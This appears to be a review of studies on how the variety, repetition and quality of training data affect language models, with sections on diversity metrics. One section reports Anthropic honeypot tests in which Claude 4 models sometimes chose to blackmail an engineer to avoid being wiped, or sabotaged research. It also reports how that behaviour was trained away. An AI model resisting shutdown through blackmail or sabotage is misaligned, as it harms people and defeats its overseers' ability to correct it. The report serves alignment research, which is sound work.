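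In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 problem-generating environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. They kept 50 for testing and trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. Accuracy on the 50 unseen environments improved with each increase, and they report no threshold. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so even the models trained on one did not lack examples, just as the CoinRun agents did not lack levels. They used only one collection of each size, so the results may partly depend on which environments each collection contained.

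Zeng and colleagues also trained on all 400 environments, starting from a small model that had stopped improving on a dataset of about 136,000 problems. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old dataset raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. This is direct evidence that new kinds of problem can help when more training on the old ones adds little. But the new environments also became harder as the model improved, and the researchers show that this adjustment helps by itself, so the number of environments was not the only cause of the gain.

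A later study found much less benefit from adding environments. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 50 or 300 environments. They also joined environments into chains, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. A chain might sort a list and then add up its first three numbers. In some problems, the model had to put scrambled steps in the right order. The table shows average scores on benchmarks not used in training. The model scored 49.2 before training.

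| Training problems | 50 environments | 300 environments |
|---|---|---|
| From separate environments | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| From combined environments | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Using six times as many separate environments added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Combining the 300 environments added a more convincing 1.5 points, but combined problems are also harder, so the gain may not come from variety alone. When Xiang and colleagues varied the length of the chains from two steps to six, the average moved between 50.7 and 51.2 with no steady trend.

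The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Zeng and colleagues started from one environment and tested on others from their own collection, while Xiang and colleagues started from 50 and tested on outside benchmarks. Both results would fit a pattern in which performance rises quickly at first and then flattens as environments are added.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding environments when models learn to use software tools. Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second would be expected to help less even if every environment were equally useful.

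The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a much larger project, with more than 45,000 software environments, in which performance on a programming benchmark rose log-linearly. Each doubling of the data therefore added about the same number of points, with no sudden change at any particular size.

Even a few types of problem can make a difference. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. The model trained on the synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. The two sets also differed in ways other than variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having four environments.

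Researchers looking for a threshold in such data would first have to decide what counts as one task. Fifty environments allow up to 2,450 ordered pairs of different environments, if every output fits every input. Counting each pair as a task would make Xiang and colleagues' smaller combined collection far more varied than 300 separate environments. Defining a task is even harder for ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large text collection into tasks, whereas in their own experiment each list of weights was one task by definition.

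## Narrow and varied data in training large language models

Post-training data for a large language model rarely divides into countable tasks, but developers can still compare the results of training on narrower and broader data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one such comparison. It concerns misconduct rather than wrong answers, but the problem is similar. A model may learn to behave well in scenarios like those it trained on without learning a rule that covers other situations.

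### A model that could resort to blackmail

Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the model reads and answers an organisation's emails and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that a man called Kyle is going to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him or accept being wiped. Other honeypots give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

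In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether training for other skills had caused it, and whether the safety training had a gap. They mainly blame a gap. The vast majority of the safety data consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no software tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it did not prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools.

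The researchers suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also found that further reinforcement learning made models behave better in the honeypots, which is evidence against the idea that this stage of training caused the problem.

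### Training on honeypots and training on advice

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots similar to the tests, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined the unethical option. The misalignment rate, the average share of test runs in which the model misbehaved, fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, they improved the responses by adding text to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) while generating them. The text told the model to be open about its uncertainty, obey rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this text before training. The model still declined the unethical option in every transcript, but it spent more of its response explaining its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

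In a third dataset, which contained no honeypots, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold and discusses how to speed up approval and which safeguards the grid's operators would need first.

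| Data for fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, original responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Requests for advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data matched the larger honeypot dataset with about 1/28 as many tokens. *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting rate as zero in its introduction, but its detailed results imply about 1%. Nearly tripling the honeypot data did reduce the rate on the honeypot tests, from 3% to 1%.

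The models differed more on a held-out assessment, an automated check for a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on either amount of honeypot data. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. They consider such training risky because it removes the visible symptom without fixing the broader problem.

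This is consistent with the argument from agreeing rules. Every honeypot transcript fits both the rule "behave ethically" and the rule "turn down the obvious temptation in a story like this". The experiment does not show which rule the model learned, but the second would explain why it had a low honeypot rate and scored no better elsewhere.

Anthropic's released models follow a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not train on honeypots. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic changed many other parts of its training between these models.

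### What else could explain the difference

The quality of the responses may matter more than the variety of the situations. Claude wrote each response in the advice data with instructions based on its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. It then reviewed the response and rewrote it to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left out this review and rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, not much below the original model's 22%. When they instead left out a step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, higher than with the full process but within the margin of error.

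Asking for advice about varied dilemmas therefore achieved little by itself. The honeypot results also suggest that the responses matter, since better reasoning in them reduced the rate by about 12 percentage points with roughly the same amount of data.

The two kinds of data also differ in other ways. In the advice data, the AI explains what would be right for the user to do, while in the honeypots the AI itself has to act. The advice data is also less like the tests, but that does not necessarily make it more varied. Testing the effect of variety would require two sets of advice of the same size and quality, one about a few situations and the other about many. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

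The advice data also complicates their explanation of the original failure, which is that Claude 4's safety data came almost entirely from chats without tools. The advice data did too, yet it largely removed the misbehaviour in tests with tools. The lack of tools therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and what the model learned from the conversations must have mattered too.

### Adding tools that the model does not need

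A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence for variety. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on conversations in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safety training. Most of these conversations originally had a short system prompt or none. The researchers made new versions that kept the user messages but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that were never useful for answering. Some of the new system prompts tried to justify the harmful request.

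When the researchers mixed these versions into the training data, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests. They call the effect "small but significant", although in their introduction they describe the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial. The user messages stayed the same, so new harmful requests cannot explain the improvement. But the tools and system prompts changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

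*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an opinion essay, distinguishes between adding new types of decision and placing the same decisions in new contexts. The tool experiment mostly did the second. It resembles the copying task, in which varying the gap lengths helped a transformer learn a rule that did not depend on them. Training on harmful requests both with and without tools gives a model less evidence that its safety training stops applying when tools are present.

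The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Although these documents look nothing like the tests, a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, so the amount of data mattered here too. The effect of size is somewhat uncertain, though, because the smaller collections were not random subsets of the larger ones. In further experiments, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

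All of this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, mostly in the smaller Sonnet and Haiku classes. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.

### Shortcuts that hide the benefit of a larger model

In reasoning tasks, data with shortcuts can make a small model look as good as a larger one. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found this in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The researchers first checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might give the right answers, turned each rule into a program, and ran it on questions set aside for testing. They counted a rule as a plausible shortcut if it beat guessing, or always choosing the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They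 also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, helped predict the right answer.

Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a question might ask where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. To answer properly, a model has to track who saw the beans move and who knew that the others had seen it. But the answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of those with three or four layers of belief.

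To see how shortcuts affect training, the researchers fine-tuned models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts. They then tested the models on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM, 3B model | ExploreToM, 7B model | Hi-ToM, 3B model | Hi-ToM, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
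| None | 49.5 | 62.0 | 38.5 | 43.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4 | 95.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 93.2 | 94.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 95.8 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The larger model was 12.5 points ahead on ExploreToM before training, but afterward the two models were within about a point of each other. On OpenToM, one of the datasets in which the check found no shortcuts, the larger model stayed ahead. It scored 83.1% to the smaller model's 77.4% after supervised fine-tuning, and 89.1% to 83.0% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. The researchers suggest that a simple shortcut takes so little capacity to learn that a larger model has no advantage. The gap on ExploreToM may also have closed partly because scores above 93% leave little room for one model to beat another.

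The data also affected which training method looked best. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning came last for both models on ExploreToM but first on the datasets without detected shortcuts. A developer who relied on new ExploreToM questions would choose the wrong method, and testing on more of them would only increase confidence in that choice.

The drop in both models' Hi-ToM scores is harder to interpret because Hi-ToM has its own shortcut and is a poor measure of how well models reason.

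### Test questions much like the training questions

Standard benchmarks may be no better at exposing shortcuts than the new ExploreToM questions were. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. They then gave both the same test. Their "Oracle Performance Gap" is

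(A_test − A_train) / A_test,

where A_test is the accuracy of the model trained on the test questions, and A_train is the accuracy of the model trained on the training questions. One would expect a model to benefit from training on the test, but the gap was close to zero. The next table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains healthcare questions.

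| Benchmark | Before training | After 10% of the training questions | After all the training questions | After the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

On every benchmark except GSM8K, training on a tenth of the questions gave at least 90% of the improvement from training on the full set. The remaining questions added little that a test of the same kind could measure.

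A model that had learned the intended rule would also do equally well on both sets of questions, so a small gap is not evidence of a shortcut. Chen and colleagues therefore used harder tests.

Researchers used an embedding model to sort 44,785 problems by meaning, then trained models on the 2,000 closest to the centre of one cluster. They tested the models on five sets of 80 problems, each further from that centre than the last. On the closest set, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points over its score before training. The gain shrank with each step, and on the furthest set the model lost 2.5 points. A 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the closest set to a loss of 3.75 on the furthest. A loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems, so the steady decline is better evidence than the final losses. The experiment had no comparison model trained on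 2,000 problems from many clusters, which would have shown whether more varied training prevents the decline.

In another test, the researchers changed a mathematical rule and stated the new rule in the problem. One problem reversed the usual order of operations, but the model still calculated in the normal order. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones for the larger model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The researchers take this as evidence that the models recite what they have memorised. But without scores for the same models before reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether that training caused the failure or whether it was already present.

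Models with similar average scores can differ at particular difficulty levels. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on a different difficulty level of the MATH dataset. Their average accuracy across all five levels ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%. But the model trained on the easiest problems beat the others on those problems by an average of 2.6 points, and the model trained on the hardest problems beat the others on those by an average of 9.1 points. Some of this advantage may come from memorization, because the evaluation included the problems each model had trained on.

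On a separate test with equal numbers of problems from each level, models trained on harder problems did best. This MATH result is consistent with Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that a mix of levels worked better than the hardest level alone, because none of the five models was trained on a mix.

### Repeating a few hundred solutions

Repeating old examples is sometimes at least as useful as adding new ones. In pretraining, too much repetition raises the loss on held-out text. But Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) that repetition can work much better when models learn from long worked solutions.

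They took three models that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned them on solutions written by stronger models. Every run below had 51,200 updates, each on one solution, but the number of different solutions varied. Each set of solutions was a random sample from the same collection. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

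| Different solutions | Passes through the data | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well after training on 400 solutions 128 times as after training on 51,200 solutions once. Its loss on held-out solutions from the same collection rose with repetition even as its benchmark scores improved, so anyone choosing a model by this in-distribution measure would have picked the worse one.

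Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to finish an answer. Models trained for one pass through the data finished about 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. If the 24% figure applies to the Olmo3-7B run with 51,200 solutions, most of the answers that model finished must have been right, since its overall accuracy was 17%. Those answers were probably to easier questions, so the model didn't necessarily reason better than the others.

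Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes, the models trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for those trained on correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful. The result also fits the researchers' suggestion that this kind of fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The researchers have not established why repetition helps.

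The experiment doesn't show that extra examples are useless, because a model that trained on more of them saw each one fewer times. In a further experiment on mathematics problems, some runs trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes over 400 different solutions, and others for 16 passes over 1,600. When an 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions, average accuracy rose from 26.1% with the smaller set to 35.5% with the larger one. When a much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters had written them, accuracy barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.8%. The runs with more solutions also had four times as many updates, but more data of the same kind still helped when it came from the stronger model.

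Repetition also has limits. Qwen3-4B was most accurate when trained on 6,400 solutions and less than half as accurate with only 400. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition levelled off once a model could predict almost every token of its training solutions, and they recommend adding no more passes after that.

### Two good sources or sixteen

Adding sources can lower the quality of a dataset while making it more varied. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ranked 27 sources of programming questions by how well a model performed after training on each one. They then made datasets of 31,600 examples each from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources, with equal numbers of questions from each source. They trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The table gives each copy's accuracy in per cent.

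| Sources of programming questions | Average over all benchmarks | Programming benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
| Best 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| Best 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| Best 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 |
| Best 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 |

Guha and colleagues also found that one or two sources worked best for mathematics and science, and concluded that quality matters more than variety. But every source added to the best one had ranked lower by itself, so the lower quality could have outweighed any benefit from variety. Isolating the effect of variety would require combining sources of equal quality. The step from one source to two comes closest to this, and the score rose by 1.4 points. This is weak evidence for variety, because scores for the same source seem to vary by a point or more between runs.

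The researchers also compared collecting more questions with collecting more answers to each question. Several answers to one question can show different ways to solve it. In science, the average score stayed between 34.2% and 36.2% whether they asked for 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. In mathematics, 4 answers worked best and 16 came second. They chose 16 for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples because this made it easier to produce more data. Although they preferred a few good sources, performance in their experiments rose with the size of the dataset.

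### Two teachers and the same problems

The teacher, the model that writes the solutions, can make a large difference even when the problems stay the same. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, to about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned four student models on each teacher's solutions. The table shows the students' average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

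| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Trained on gpt-oss solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Every student model was more accurate when trained on solutions from gpt-oss than on those from DeepSeek-R1, although the gpt-oss solutions were harder to fit. The training loss levelled off at about 0.6 with gpt-oss and between 0.2 and 0.3 with DeepSeek-R1. Neither training the students for longer nor letting them write longer answers closed the gap in accuracy.

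Both datasets covered the same problems, so a difference in topics cannot explain these results. Li and colleagues report that existing measures of data diversity, and of how well a teacher's solutions match the student, don't explain them either. They attribute the weaker results of DeepSeek-R1's students to differences in how the teachers reason. A language model sorted the steps of the solutions by type and classed 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps as proposals of a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 was also more likely to follow one proposal with another without working out the first, and its students did the same.

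To test the explanation, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every solution and trained again. This generally hurt models trained on gpt-oss solutions more than those trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, as one would expect if more of DeepSeek-R1's steps were redundant. They then ranked DeepSeek-R1's solutions by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Qwen3-8B scored 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, 56.2% on the half with the most, and 57.4% on all the solutions. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered its score to 54.5%, so the improvement did not come from making the solutions shorter.

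Discarding half the data therefore helped because of which half was discarded. Qwen3-8B trained on the better half still scored about three points lower than when trained on gpt-oss solutions, so frequent branching, at least as measured by these words, explains only part of the difference between the teachers.

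## Measuring how much a training set covers

Li and colleagues reported that existing measures of diversity did not explain why one teacher's solutions worked better than another's. Researchers have proposed many such measures, but most compare training examples with each other rather than with a list of what a model needs to learn, so they don't measure coverage.

### Distances, clusters and tags

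Most measures start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts. A common way to compare two of them is cosine distance, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance, the average distance over every pair of examples, which can reveal a narrow dataset. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (Acuna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a language model writes questions about images from detailed captions. The model kept asking about the same prominent objects, and adding more questions soon stopped improving the models trained on them. When the researchers also gave the model a list of the objects in each image and asked for a question about each one, the average cosine similarity between questions fell from 0.82 to 0.61, and results then kept improving beyond a million questions.

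The average distance over all pairs can also hide heavy duplication. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 10,000 examples picked at random from a large pool with a set of the same size that contained only 100 distinct examples. Both sets had a pairwise-distance score of 0.634, but the second produced a much worse model. If each of the 100 examples occurs equally often, two random picks are copies of each other only 1% of the time, so the copies barely lower the average.

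Facility location adds up the distance from each item in the pool to the nearest selected item. A low total means that every item has a close representative. (Some versions add up similarities instead, so a high total is better.) Suppose five problems lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and we can select two. The problems at 0 and 10 have the greatest pairwise distance, and their facility-location total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 6. Selecting 1 and 10 reduces the total to 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. The score measures coverage only of the pool, so a gap in the pool itself, such as having no problem near 20, does not affect it.

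To compute cluster entropy, one sorts the pool into clusters of similar items and finds the share p of the selected examples that falls in each cluster. The entropy is

−Σ p log p.

The exponential of cluster entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. If the examples fill ten clusters equally, the exponential is 10. If one cluster holds 91% of the examples and the other nine hold 1% each, it is about 1.6. Cluster entropy doesn't measure differences within a cluster, so a dataset with 1,000 copies of one example in each of the ten clusters would get the top score.

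A fourth approach replaces embeddings with skill tags. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a list of skills that GPT-4 had extracted from two collections of mathematics problems. Another language model tagged each training problem with the skills it required, and the researchers computed the entropy of the resulting tags. Tags are easier for a person to check than distances between embeddings, but a skill missing from the list cannot affect the score.

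### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a collection without sorting them into categories. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Dividing every entry by the number of items gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the variation that lies in one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

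Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

Four items are enough to see how it works.

| Four items | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½ | 2 | 0.67 |
| Three identical, one different | ¾, ¼ | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For three identical items and one different item, the entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562, and its exponential is about 1.75. The formula used earlier for the effective number of meanings, 1/Σw², would give 1.6 because common items have more influence on it.

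The Vendi score also handles partial similarity. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼, so they count as 1.75 items. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, a 2026 study, a model wrote solutions using between 1 and 64 problem-solving strategies. The Vendi score rose with the number of strategies but stayed below it, as expected if some strategies overlap.

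A Vendi score depends heavily on how one measures similarity, so it can't be read as the true number of different items in a dataset. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) computed Vendi scores for a collection of chest X-rays. The score was 3.0 when they compared the images pixel by pixel, 5.2 when they used features from an image-recognition network, and 28.5 when they used a description of the edges in each image.

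### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed their own score, NovelSum, to combine the strengths of distance and cluster measures. It adds up a novelty score for every example. The novelty of example i is

v(i) = Σ d(i, j) × √density(j) / rank(j),

where the sum runs over all the other examples j and d is the distance between embeddings. The nearest example has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on.

Dividing by rank gives close neighbours more influence, which prevents distant examples from hiding duplicates. Suppose an example is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 away from three others. Leaving density aside, its novelty is 0.1 + 0.5/2 + 0.9/3 = 0.65. Moving the nearest example 0.3 further away would raise the novelty by 0.3, but moving the furthest one by the same amount would raise it by only 0.1.

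The density of an example is 1 divided by the sum of its distances to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, so it is high where the pool is crowded. Embeddings of mathematics and programming problems lie close together even when the problems differ in substance. The density factor compensates by increasing the distances there.

To test the score, Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, using different selection methods, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each one. GPT-4 then graded the models on two chat benchmarks. The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B with 25 datasets. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

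| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

The facility location results show that a high correlation on one model may not carry over to another. NovelSum was more consistent across models, but its result for Llama depends on its settings. The correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.55 without the division by rank, and to 0.76 without the square root on density. If the researchers chose these settings using the same datasets, the Qwen result is the fairer test.

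The comparison also included datasets full of duplicates, and random samples from weaker sources such as Dolly, which one company's employees wrote. These may have worse answers as well as less variety, and a score can look good just by ranking very poor datasets last. Using NovelSum to choose the training data provides better evidence. Llama-3-8B averaged 6.47 out of 10 on one benchmark after training on examples that maximised NovelSum, compared with 6.18 for a random selection and 6.33 for the best of the other methods. The gain is modest, and neither benchmark focuses on reasoning.

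### From embeddings to gradients

Two mathematics problems can need the same reasoning or different reasoning, regardless of how similar their stories are. Embeddings often reflect the story more than the reasoning. Jung and colleagues therefore compared examples by their gradients, as Kazdan and colleagues did with documents.

This choice has a mathematical justification. If a model takes a small training step on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by an amount roughly proportional to

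∇loss(z) · ∇loss(z′),

the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one example helps with the other. When developers don't know what a model will face, examples with many different gradients should prepare it for a wider range of problems. This last step is a hypothesis, which the researchers went on to test.

They call their score G-Vendi and compute it in three steps:

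1. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, processes each problem and its solution. The researchers compute the gradient of its loss and scale it to length 1. They don't train this model, which serves only to compare examples.
2. The gradient has about half a billion numbers, one for each parameter. Multiplying it by a random matrix of 1s and −1s shortens it to 1,024 numbers and, with high probability, approximately preserves the inner products between gradients (up to a constant factor).
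3. The inner products serve as the similarities in the Vendi formula. The exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues is the G-Vendi score.

Shortening the gradients also reduces the computation in the last step. For 100,000 examples, the full similarity table would have ten billion entries, but a table with 1,024 rows and columns has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the researchers never need the larger one. The smaller table also means the score can't exceed 1,024, whatever the size of the dataset. In practice the score was far lower, about 100 for some sets of 50,000 problems, so it is not a count of the different kinds of problem in the data.

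### Three hundred training runs

Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi on mathematics and on natural-language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate a pool of 1.5 million examples. They drew 300 training sets from these pools, each with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples. They sampled some sets at random, made some more varied by taking examples evenly from different clusters, and made others less varied by repeatedly adding examples similar to those already in the set.

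They then fine-tuned a small model on each training set (Llama-3.2-1B for mathematics, DeBERTa-v3-large for inference) and tested it on seven benchmarks unlike the problems that had seeded the pool. They divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the whole pool and averaged the results. A score of 100% therefore means matching that model, not getting every answer right.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and this out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

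| Measure | Mathematics | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of skill tags | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

G-Vendi did best, though it uses a far smaller model than the embedding and tagging methods. Its results were fairly stable when the researchers changed the model that supplied the gradients. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.90 with the original model and 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but 0.77 with a version of Qwen that had only been pretrained.

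More data generally improved out-of-distribution performance, but a varied set of 10,000 examples often beat a less varied set of 100,000. The researchers had deliberately made some of the larger sets narrow, so this doesn't mean that a developer can normally discard nine tenths of a dataset without loss.

In-distribution (ID) performance depended more on volume. The ID test used new problems from the two collections that seeded the mathematics pool. Very low diversity reduced ID accuracy, but among sets of 100,000 examples, raising the G-Vendi score above about 40 did not consistently improve it. A developer who judged datasets by an ID test might therefore miss much of the benefit of varying the examples.

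### Varied reasoning and varied personas

Researchers often make synthetic problems more varied by asking a language model to write them for different personas, such as a nurse or a chess player. Jung and colleagues tested whether this provides the kind of variety a model needs by generating two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. One set started from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, so its reasoning was varied but its range of topics was narrower. The other started from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas.

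They drew smaller training sets from each. Performance is again a percentage of what the model trained on the whole pool achieved.

| Training set | OOD performance | G-Vendi | Vendi score with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with varied reasoning | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| 10,000 with varied personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| 50,000 with varied reasoning | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| 50,000 with varied personas | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

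Varied reasoning gave much better results, and G-Vendi ranked the sets correctly. The embedding score ranked them in the opposite order, though at 50,000 examples the difference was within the variation between runs.

Personas change the semantic distribution by adding new topics, not just new wordings. In mathematics, however, a wider range of topics did not make up for a narrow range of methods. Increasing the number of persona problems from 10,000 to 50,000 raised performance by only four points, and 10,000 problems with varied reasoning outperformed both sets.

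Adding examples of the same kind also raises the G-Vendi score, from 63 to 104, so scores are comparable only between sets of equal size. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) control for size by computing a different diversity score on 2,000 random prompts from each dataset.

### Filling sparse clusters

Jung and colleagues also used gradients to decide which new examples to keep. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, groups existing examples with similar gradients into clusters. A language model writes new problems after seeing five examples from the dataset, and the method keeps only the problems that fall in the smaller half of the clusters. It then repeats the process with the enlarged dataset.

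For mathematics, the researchers compared Prismatic Synthesis with keeping everything the language model wrote, and with adding personas. When they kept everything, results levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 problems. Adding personas gave the best results below 5,000 problems but also levelled off. With Prismatic Synthesis, results kept improving past 100,000 problems. The comparison stopped at 100,000 for the other two methods, so ten times as many problems from an unchanged generator might still have helped.

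A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million problems from Prismatic Synthesis averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The best comparison model of the same size averaged 72.8%, although the solutions in its training data came from a much larger teacher model. The two models also differed in their starting point and in other aspects of their training data, so this result is weaker evidence about variety than the comparison of generation methods.

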